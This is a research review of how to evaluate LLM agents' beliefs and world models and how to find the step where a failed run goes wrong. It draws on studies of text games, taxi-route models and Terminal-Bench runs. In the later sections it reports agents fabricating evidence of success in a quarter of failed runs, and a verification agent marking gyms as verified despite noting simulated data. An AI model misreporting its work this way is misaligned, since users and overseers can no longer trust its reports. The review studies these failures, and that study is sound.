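*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, May 2026) splits the agent into two models. The first writes a list of short claims about the environment, and the second uses that list, the goal and the latest observation to choose an action, without seeing the full history. Each claim is labelled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. In a text adventure, for example, the first model might write that it is "confirmed" that the agent is in the pantry and that the location of the cookbook is "unknown".

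During training, a third language model grades the claims. It receives the true state of the game and calculates

correctness = (correct claims + 0.5 × partly correct claims) / verifiable claims.

A claim is partly correct if the fact is true but the label is badly chosen. A second score checks whether the list kept up with the latest observation:

tracking = [new facts recorded / (new facts recorded + new facts missed)] × (1 − stale claims / all claims).

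A claim counts as stale here only if the new observation contradicts it. If an observation reveals four facts, the agent records three of them, and one of its ten claims is stale, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

The trained agent, based on Qwen3-4B, completed an average of 79.3% of tasks across three text games. A version trained to choose actions directly completed 74.0%. When the researchers reduced the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown", success fell to 65.3%, so the finer labels helped the model that chose the actions.

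Grading the beliefs had a less consistent effect. Without the correctness and tracking scores in training, average success fell to 75.3%, but success in the cooking game rose from 69% to 82%.

Singh and colleagues checked the labels by converting them to probabilities, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown". The Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.40 at the start of a run to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 of random guessing, although they describe it as well below that figure.

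The score is poor partly because converting the labels to probabilities treats "unknown" as certainty that the claim is false, when it should mean that the agent has no idea. Early in the runs, 68% of the claims labeled "unknown" were true. Scoring them as 0 gives an average penalty of 0.68, while scoring them as 0.5 would give 0.25. The score may also have improved simply because the agent used "unknown" less often as it explored. The most confident labels worked well, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims being true.

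The correctness score has a similar problem. The grader's instructions give only half credit for calling something "unknown" if it is directly observable in the true state. But the grader has access to the whole game, while the agent sees only one room at a time, so the agent can lose credit for saying that it doesn't know what is behind a closed door. Grading only facts the agent could know would avoid this.

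### Giving a frozen agent a belief state to query

Agent-BRACE changes the model's training and its context at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much good beliefs help by themselves. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) isolated the effect of beliefs by leaving the models unchanged. Separate software tracked the state, and the agent could send it queries such as "where is the egg?"

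The software returned a ranked list of possible places. In the household game ALFWorld, it first gave every place where the game might put the egg the same probability. If there were four such places, each would get 25%. If the agent then searched one and found no egg, that place would drop to zero and the other three would rise to 33%.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three text games, using two scaffolds. They compared the belief queries with a tool that warned the agent about invalid actions. Offering both improved every agent's results and usually worked better than either one alone. Sonnet gained little in two of the games because it already completed most tasks, but it gained substantially in BabyAI, where the agent sees only part of a grid.

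The two smaller models did worse when their belief state left out the probabilities for unseen objects, so a simple record of past observations didn't account for the improvement. In another test, some hiding places were more likely than others. Agents that received only the list of possible places eventually did about as well as those that also received the probabilities, but needed more steps.

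However, Kumar and colleagues wrote the belief software by hand for each game and gave it the game's rules for placing objects. In one task, the egg was in the garbage can. Sonnet ran out of steps searching shelves and drawers where the game never puts eggs, but found the egg when the software listed only the possible places. Part of the gain therefore came from information the agent could not have observed. The experiment shows that agents can use accurate beliefs, but it does not show that they can form such beliefs themselves.

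### State errors in a graph search

Sometimes the task itself requires the agent to record the state, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask for it. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (November 2026) trained models to solve puzzles in which rules turn one set of resources into another. The model explores the possible inventories and marks each result as new or already visited. A program then replays the search and finds the first error.

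Across 24,000 responses, the program found 5,318 first errors. Of these, 4,904 (92%) occurred at steps where the model had to record a new or repeated state. In 3,602 cases, the model applied the right rule and calculated the right inventory but was wrong about whether it had seen that inventory before.

State tracking caused most first errors partly because it made up 57% of all the opportunities for an error. The model made a first error at only about 0.28% of these steps, compared with 1.15% of the steps where it wrote out the final plan. State tracking was still much less reliable than choosing which state to explore next, where the rate was about 0.01%.

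Li and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by restarting 767 failed searches from just before the model confused a new state with a visited one. When they told the model whether the state was new, the share of fully correct searches rose from 16.5% to 44.5%. The share with a valid final plan rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%, because a puzzle can have several solutions. A grader that checked only the final plan would have missed most of the state errors.

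The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters specially for these puzzles. The models worked entirely in text, without tools or a changing environment. The 92% figure therefore does not estimate how often state errors come first in large general-purpose agents.

### Does the answer reflect what guides the action?

Asking an agent about the state can change what it does next, because the answer becomes part of its context. Zhang and colleagues found that models did slightly worse on spatial questions when they had to write out their map first. But in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), agents did better when they predicted the result of each action, compared the prediction with the observation and then updated a written description of the state. This raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks from 47.6% to 49.8%.

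Asking in a copy avoids this problem, but the answer may still differ from what guides the agent's actions. In the room experiment, the correlation between the correctness of an agent's map and its success on later questions was 0.42 to 0.47 in text and 0.57 to 0.65 with images, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the written map is a useful but incomplete report of the information the model has.

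Yes-or-no questions demand less writing. Wang and colleagues added questions such as "Is the key currently in the box?" to the history and read the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" before it answered. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history, so they subtracted the preference the model showed without any history:

belief = (yes score − no score, with history) − (yes score − no score, without history).

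A positive result means the history makes the model lean toward "yes". The researchers applied this measure to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored its latest observation. On average, the belief was still wrong after the observation. When they added a description of the true state, the beliefs became correct and task success rose markedly. This suggests the measured beliefs affect behavior, although the description could also have helped in other ways.

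An agent may also pass one kind of question and fail another. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether an agent notices that a belief is outdated, rejects a question that assumes the old state, and uses the new state in later tasks. For the flight agent, an evaluator could ask for the current price, then ask how to pay "the 180 dollars", and then let it choose a flight. Chao and colleagues found that models often accept outdated assumptions in a user's question, so a carelessly worded question could cause the error the test is meant to detect. Evaluators can also infer beliefs without asking questions, from the agent's behavior or the model's internals.

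### A judge needs the true state

A language model can match free-form statements to a list of facts, but the facts must come from another source. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent reported that nobody had created a certain page in a company's records, although the event log showed that the page existed. Two language models that saw only the question and the answer scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1 because it sounded plausible.

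Some test environments have no database to take a snapshot of. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), one language model simulates the tools and another infers the state of the imaginary database from the agent's calls. This makes new test scenarios easier to build, but the inferred state can be wrong. If the agent's account doesn't match the inferred state, the evaluator has to check the calls before deciding which is wrong.

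## Judging whether an implicit world model matches reality

An agent's world model is its picture of the possible states and of what actions do to them. The model is implicit if the agent never writes it down, so an evaluator has to infer it. In the admin panel run, the agent knew which access the employee had, but it may have been wrong about what the tool would do. Comparing its beliefs with the database would not reveal a mistake about an action's effect.

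### The present state and the effects of actions

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two kinds of knowledge, *z* for what the agent believes about the current situation and *W* for what it believes about how the environment responds to actions. For the flight agent, "the 12:40 costs 220 dollars extra" belongs to *z*, and "the booking tool charges the fare at booking" belongs to *W*.

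An agent can correctly predict the effects of its actions and still be wrong about the current state of the world. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a car about to change lanes. The driving software may predict exactly how the car will move but have no information about whether another car is in the blind spot. If it only simulates the lane change instead of checking the blind spot first, it may treat the lane as empty and go ahead.

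A wrong prediction can therefore have more than one cause. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, split the probability of the next observation into its parts. With a finite number of states, it is

*P*(*o*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × Ω(*o*′ | *s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. *T* is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into *s*′, and Ω is the probability that the agent then observes *o*′. An agent with a perfect *T* will still predict badly if it starts from the wrong *s*.

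One simulator predicts the results of actions without executing them, but it can first look up information in the real environment through read-only tools. With GPT-5.4 as the simulator and one simulated attempt per task, agents completed 49.1% of retail tasks in τ-bench, compared with 5.3% with an older simulator that worked from a fixed prompt. The new simulator could also run code, so access to the state may not explain the whole gain. Still, an evaluator who wants to test *W* should give the agent the true state first.

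### Three sources of evidence

| Evidence | Input | Procedure | Score | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | A real history and a proposed action | Compare the predicted observation with the real one | Share of correct predictions | Errors that build up over many steps, and knowledge the agent doesn't use when it acts |
| Choices | The agent's actions under many known goals | Work out which effects of actions would make those choices good ones | Error in the estimated effects | Other world models that lead to the same choices |
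| Activations | The numbers the model computes between input and output | Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the state from them | Share of states read correctly | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |

### Predicting the next observation

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the record of a text game and the next action, then asked them to predict the game's response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. In the household game ALFWorld, where the models also received a full description of the initial state, GPT-5 scored 35%. With three examples in its prompt, it scored 67%, but it completed 91% of the tasks when acting as an agent.

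A low score doesn't prove that an agent has a bad world model. Part of GPT-5's low score probably came from not knowing how the game words its messages, which an agent doesn't need to know.

A high score is also hard to interpret. After training on recorded games, the small model Qwen2.5-7B predicted 99.9% of responses in ALFWorld and 79% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Even occasional errors can ruin a long run, so Li, Wang and colleagues let agents act inside the trained model's simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They calculated

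consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of agents acting in the real environment.

The ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. Many wrong predictions were evidently harmless, but enough caused problems to make the simulated shop unreliable. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar gap for agents that operate computers. Models can identify the next state fairly reliably but are much worse at planning a whole procedure.

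An agent may not act on its predictions, just as it may not act on its answers to questions about the current state. For example, a flight-booking agent might correctly predict that a fare can rise during a wait and still pay without checking the fare.

### Inferring the effects of actions from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) showed how to estimate the effects of actions from an agent's choices alone. The evaluator gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and records which way it tries.

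Suppose a worn key opens a lock on 70% of attempts. Before making ten attempts, the agent must commit to either at most *k* successes or more than *k*. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. When *k* is 6, "more than six" has a probability of 65%, so the agent chooses that. When *k* is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, so the agent switches. An evaluator can use the switch at 7 out of 10 to estimate that the key works about 70% of the time, without asking the agent about the key.

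Richens and colleagues proved that the error of such an estimate has an upper limit:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

*P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate. The agent must handle goals with up to *n* successive subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error in *P̂* is at most about 0.10 when *n* is 51 and 0.05 when *n* is 201. Agents that can pursue longer goals therefore need a more accurate world model.

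The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the guaranteed accuracy is lower for agents that choose at random.

The result shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that knows the effects of its actions but plans badly can seem not to know them. If an agent is only good at goals that it must meet immediately after its first action, evaluators can't learn anything about the probabilities from its choices. The method also requires many precisely defined goals. Richens and colleagues tried it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, which is much simpler than an airline database.

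### Same state, same continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests of which action sequences a model treats as possible. The model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and different continuations after histories that lead to different states.

Suppose an agent is in a room with a brass key, a steel key and a locked door. It can hold one key at a time. It can turn either key in the lock, but only the brass key opens the door.

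| History | State | Possible next actions | Is "turn the key, go through the door" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take brass | Brass key in hand, door locked | Drop, turn | Yes |
| Take steel, drop it, take brass | Brass key in hand, door locked | Drop, turn | Yes |
| Take steel | Steel key in hand, door locked | Drop, turn | No |

A model that tracks only whether the agent is holding a key does not distinguish the brass key from the steel one, which Vafa and colleagues call a distinction error. A model that tracks the first key the agent touched will treat the two ways of getting the brass key differently, which is a compression error. Both models still give the right next actions for every history in the table, and their mistakes appear only when the evaluator looks two actions ahead.

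The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, explains why this works. For any two distinct states, some sequence of actions is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one action at a time can miss the difference.

To score distinction, Vafa and colleagues compare the shortest separating sequences in the real environment with those in the model:

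- recall = real separating sequences that also separate the histories in the model / all real separating sequences
- precision = the model's separating sequences that are real / all of the model's separating sequences

When two histories lead to the same state, any sequence of actions that is possible after one is also possible after the other. The model passes only if it treats the same sequences as possible after both. Language models give every action some probability, so the researchers counted an action as possible if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

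### Valid turns from a wrong map

A model can almost always choose valid moves without tracking the state at all. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A column is a valid choice until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained models to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and earlier turns. Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes on a slightly altered map, and some on random routes. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the valid turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

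| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest, altered map | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The percentages in the second column are rounded, and no model was perfect. Models trained on shortest routes had learned to drive well from places good drivers usually reach. A single forced turn could take them somewhere their training rarely covered, where they chose streets that didn't exist. Detours at only 1% of turns reduced the share of valid rides from 99% to 66% for the model trained on shortest routes.

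The model trained on random routes did much better, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its directions, some streets had impossible orientations or crossed over others. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors at the same rate to directions from the true map. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to Manhattan's actual streets.

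General language models had similar problems. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in one test but scored only 0.21 on compression, which means it often judged the same seating situation differently when different clues had led to it.

### Looking inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion about the model trained on random routes. They found a distinct pattern in its activations for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time.

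A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also edited the activations. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the activation pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The model chose the turn that was right for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection.

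According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model's internal map is good, but the model sometimes loses track of its position. The signal that encodes its position weakens on long rides when the destination is still far away, and the patterns for other intersections interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3% and the success rate with frequent detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

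They also question what the compression test measures. They inspected 146 pairs of histories that led to the same place. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations indicated the same intersection after both histories. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the position was still correct. A low score can therefore mean that the rest of the ride is difficult.

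This is a strong objection for the model trained on random routes, although its compression score only rose from 0.52 to 0.69 when the researchers strengthened the signal. The objection doesn't hold for the models trained on the two kinds of shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Either problem would get a passenger lost, but a developer would need to improve the random-route model's tracking of the present state and the other models' maps.

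### New questions and unfamiliar environments

Later tests check whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict planetary orbits, and its predictions were accurate even for new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had learned Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force correctly. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

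They applied the same idea to board games. They gave every board position a random label, trained the models on a few of the labels and examined their predictions for the rest. Two move sequences that lead to the same position should get the same label, and different positions should usually get different ones. The models tended to group different positions together when they had the same legal next moves.

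Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let agents explore an unfamiliar environment first. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with their own rules. An agent can try actions and restart the world as often as it likes, without any reward. It then faces one of three tasks:

- **Prediction:** choose the missing part of a final scene from six options.
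- **Change detection:** report when one of the rules changed. A late answer gets partial credit, and an early one gets none.
- **Planning:** bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without restarting.

People did better than all five models on every type of task. The models were from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of the gap is out of date. The comparison also favored people, because each model had one attempt per problem, while the human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by different people.

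On AutumnBench, people often restarted a world and repeated similar actions, as one would in an experiment. Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart once in 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also tended to keep the rules they first inferred, even after identifying evidence against them. A low score can therefore come from poor exploration, poor revision of the inferred rules or poor use of a correct world model, and an evaluator needs the exploration record as well as the score to tell which.

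### Two world models, the same actions

Even a perfect score may be consistent with more than one world model. Suppose an agent has to leave a locked room in each of 100 test tasks. Every room contains only one key, which is brass, and the agent always gets out.

| Task | Agent believes only brass keys work | Agent believes any key works |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tests: a brass key on the table | Takes the brass key, turns it, leaves | Takes the brass key, turns it, leaves |
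| New test: a steel key by the door, a brass key at the far end of the room | Walks to the brass key | Takes the steel key |

Testing the agent in another thousand rooms with only a brass key would not show whether it believes that any key will work or that only a brass key will. Adding a steel key would, provided that the steel key is clearly closer to the agent and the agent has only enough steps to try one key. If the keys were side by side, an agent that believed any key would work might take the brass one by chance. If the agent had enough steps to try both, it might try the steel key first even if it believed that only brass would work.

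Some differences between an agent's world model and reality can't be detected by any task in the same environment. Suppose a lamp above the door turns green whenever the lock opens. The lock may control the lamp, or the lamp's circuit may control the lock. Turning the key always changes both, so an agent can meet every possible goal in the room without knowing which is true. If the bulb were removed, an agent that thinks the lock depends on the lamp would replace the bulb first, while one that thinks the lamp depends on the lock would just turn the key. Richens and colleagues make the general point that coping with a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

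An evaluator can also mistake a goal for a belief, as in the flight example, since an agent that walks to the brass key may just want it. Richens and colleagues can infer the effects of actions only because they know the agent's goal. If the goal is uncertain, the evaluator can combine methods, for example by asking the agent what would happen if someone turned the steel key. An evaluator with access to the activations could also swap the patterns for the two keys and see whether the agent changes direction.

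### Does an agent need the whole map?

On one view, a world model needs only the distinctions that the agent's tasks require, so testing it against a complete map sets the wrong standard. If an agent will only ever encounter brass keys, a model in which any key works causes no errors. A flight-booking agent's model must represent that fares can change, but not how the airline calculates them.

This view has good support. Richens and colleagues found that agents with limited goals or imperfect success rates don't have to learn rare effects of their actions. Beckmann and colleagues found that grouping similar states can even help. Their taxi model stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal.

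Agents can also look things up when they need them. Suppose a customer's record points to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to an exception, with ten possibilities at each of the three links. Li, Inan and colleagues proved that an agent that follows this chain needs at most four reads. An agent that must choose all its reads in advance needs close to 1,000 for reliable predictions.

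But the argument depends on knowing the agent's tasks in advance. The models trained on shortest routes could make all the distinctions they needed until the first detour. The fare increase during the wait was also rare, and it cost the customer 40 dollars. An agent that handles a wider range of tasks needs a more complete world model.

For an agent with a narrow job, an evaluator can list the distinctions between states that matter for its tasks and for likely disturbances, then test whether the agent makes them. For example, a flight-booking agent may not need to distinguish two seats in the same row, but it does need to distinguish a held fare from one that can still change. A complete world model is a more reasonable standard for an agent that has to handle whatever comes up.

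### When the rules contradict training

A world model learned in training can be accurate in general and wrong about the environment at hand. Wang, Yuan and colleagues designed EvoBelief, released in October 2026, for this situation. The language model stays unchanged, and the scaffold stores what the agent learns about the environment as rules of the form

*C* and *A* ⇒ *Y*,

meaning that if condition *C* holds and the agent does *A*, then *Y* will follow. When a prediction fails, the agent proposes a rule that would explain the result. It may then run an experiment, having fixed in advance which results would count for and against the rule. A rule can guide actions only after enough support from separate episodes, objects and tests. Later counterexamples narrow the rule or remove it.

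One test uses a grid world with a locked door, three keys and a box in the room beyond. The red key matches the door but doesn't open it. The blue key works in the first 20 episodes and the green key in the next 20, with no notice of the change. In one version, the agent can lift the box only after closing the door and emptying its hands.

In that version, EvoBelief with Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 61.7% of episodes before the key changed and 95% afterwards. Without learned rules, it solved none. The researchers had used these test streams during development, but on new ones, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% without learned rules. When they also shuffled the names of colors and rooms, it solved 80.8%, so it wasn't relying on familiar names. Without experiments, it did no better than the system without learned rules.

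Written rules are easier to check than implicit ones, because an evaluator can compare them with the rules of the environment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the agent's written rules affected its behavior. When the agent kept its rules and experiments but didn't carry out the plans based on them, its success rate fell.

In DiscoveryWorld, a set of simulated science problems, evaluators score task completion and knowledge separately. In the harder version of one problem, agents had to find out which nutrients make a seed grow. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 cases and scored 33% for knowledge of the rule, while two other systems based on GPT-5.4 completed 9 each but scored zero for knowledge. In another problem, agents had to work out a law from their measurements and use it to calculate the setting for a reactor. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal cases and 7 of 12 harder ones,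 while the other systems completed none.

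## Finding the step where a run goes wrong

When a run fails, its developer needs to know which step to fix. The original error often happens before the step where the problem becomes visible. To find it, researchers read the record of the run, or change one step and let the agent continue from there.

### Four points in a failed run

The step where a run "went wrong" can mean any of four points. The table shows all four for the original flight run, in which the agent paid $220 extra although the customer's limit was $200.

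| Point | Meaning | In the flight run |
|---|---|---|
| First error | The first step at which the agent goes wrong, whether or not it recovers | Step 4, the malformed request |
| Decisive error | The error that leads to the failure | Step 5, the payment based on an old price |
| Lock-in | The point after which nobody observed a recovery | Step 5, if the agent can't get the money back |
| First visible sign | The first output that reveals the problem | Step 5, the confirmation of a 220-dollar charge |

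If a developer fixed only the first error, the run would be one step shorter and the customer would still pay too much.

In longer runs, these points can be far apart. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and change into its directory. The command printed nothing and did not change the directory, but the agent took the lack of output to mean that it had worked. By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong directory, and it wrote every page of the site there. It got the error "not a git repository" only at step 23, when it tried to save the pages to the repository.

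Zhao and colleagues calculate two intervals from these points:

- fix window = lock-in − decisive error = 6 − 2 = 4 steps
- observability lag = first visible sign − lock-in = 23 − 6 = 17 steps

This was a state error, and printing the current directory would have exposed it at any time. Lock-in means that the annotators saw no recovery, not that recovery was impossible. Even at step 23, the agent could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository.

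### How early the decisive error comes

The run comes from a July 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues of seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They analyzed 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs, with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked them against each full run. The two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, although they may have agreed more often because they saw the same draft. The models date from 2025, so current agents may fail at different rates.

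The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in around step 12 and the first visible sign around step 16. The median fix window, in which the agent could still recover, was only one step. This is shorter than the roughly five-step gap between the median error and median lock-in because the difference between two medians isn't generally the median of the differences. The windows varied widely, with lock-in at the same step as the decisive error in 39% of failed runs and more than ten steps later in 20%. The median for visible signs leaves out runs that never showed one, but survival estimates can take those runs into account.

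Most decisive errors (57.9%) were "epistemic", meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted without checking. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and the remaining 9.4% came mostly from obstacles in the environment. The epistemic errors included false premises, misread output and ignored signals (39.2% of all decisive errors), which are mostly state errors, and neglected requirements (14.9%), which are goal errors.

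In one example of a false premise, an agent had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually built the folder in the wrong place, then checked the folder's access rights, which were correct. The agent's second command had created the right folder before it reached the part that used `sudo`.

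### First mistakes in TRAVERSE

Rahman and colleagues looked for the first error instead of the decisive one. In a study released in September 2026, they analyzed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and published 1,423 of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. A step counts as a mistake only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision that changes something, instead of just reading.
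- The decision is wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The second condition rules out hindsight, which can change which step an annotator labels. In the website run, the command at step 2 was reasonable given what the agent knew, so an annotator following this rule might choose a later step, where the agent relied on being in the repository without having checked.

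Two annotators worked independently, and their kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. The numbers of runs were as follows:

| | No first mistake found | First mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 808 | 343 |
| Task failed | 588 | 779 |

In 69.5% of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake, the agent never recovered, meaning that it didn't solve the task. Agents recovered in 72% of such runs in software engineering but in only 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since failing tests and error reports in software engineering reveal mistakes that the agent missed.

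About 30% of the solved runs contained a first mistake. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of their successful runs, but they counted any problematic step, including small errors that still left the solution within reach. The two studies also used different tasks, so comparing the percentages gives little evidence about which agents were less prone to error.

### Do errors cause more errors?

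In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from one step to the next.

These figures alone don't prove that one error causes another, because some runs may be error-prone throughout. Suppose that 95% of runs have a 1% chance of error at every step, that the other 5% have a 50% chance, and that no error affects any later step. If all runs are equally long, a step is wrong about 37% of the time after a wrong step and 2% of the time after a correct one, which is close to the result in software engineering.

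The content of the mistakes provides better evidence. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of these were fresh, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. Reasoning and planning errors accounted for 46% of first mistakes. The two models agreed only moderately on which errors were fresh (kappa 0.64), so the exact shares are uncertain.

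### Evidence that agents didn't use

If an early false belief causes a run to fail, later observations may contradict that belief. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such contradictions in 95 failed runs. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question-answering tasks. A person marked the decisive step in each run in the collection.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. They received it but never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, one agent responsible for verification noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

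The researchers also compared the origin of each failure with the step marked in Who&When. The two were the same in 40 of the 88 runs. The origin was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it was earlier, this was usually because the agent's plan already contained a wrong assumption, which the agent acted on at the marked step. Both labels can be right, since correcting either step might have prevented the failure.

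A language model produced these labels, as it did the study's timing figures, and no human checked them. The model was also told that every run had failed, which may have made contradicting evidence easier to find than it would be during a run. Model and human labels were within one step of each other in 59% of runs, which provides some support but doesn't test the 72% figure.

### What recovery requires

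Agents need to respond to signs of trouble, but responding doesn't guarantee recovery. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, error signals were visible in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12.

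Rahman and colleagues found that, in both software engineering and computer use, agents that acknowledged their first mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. An agent may see that something is wrong and still misdiagnose it. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents often changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. None of the responses in their sample fully removed the error, partly because the sample included only failed runs.

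In 24% of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench, the agent misdiagnosed the problem and spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong one. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps after lock-in. Agents also fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to the failure rather than its cause.

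Evaluators can measure recovery directly by starting agents from a state in which something has already gone wrong. Lim and colleagues did this with 80 phone tasks and found that two models with similar success rates from the beginning differed greatly in their ability to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the tasks from the beginning and 40 when it took over just after another agent's first error. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model specialized in operating apps, solved 45 from the beginning but only 26 after taking over.

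In a larger set of 312 cases, the best remedy depended on when the error occurred. If it occurred within the first few steps, returning the agent to the state just before the error raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points. If the agent had already taken seven or more steps, this raised the success rate by only 3.4 points. Leaving the error in place and supplying a good next action instead of a bad one made almost no difference for early errors but raised the success rate by 5.9 points for late ones.

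Returning to an earlier step doesn't help if the cause of the error came before that step. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

### How well models locate the error

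Reading long runs takes people a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in each TRAVERSE run. The best judge in software engineering, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs. In computer use, GPT-5.5 did best with 32.3%. The judges often came close, and GPT-5.5's score in software engineering rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct.

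Deciding whether a run contained a mistake at all was easier, but the judges made different kinds of errors. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed runs.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, which makes it hard to design a good reward. Let *R*_c be the share of correct steps that the model labels correct and *R*_i the share of wrong steps that it catches. If the reward were the average of the two, a model that called every step correct would get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 without finding a single mistake. For failed runs, the researchers therefore used

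reward = 0.7 × *R*_c × *R*_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0).

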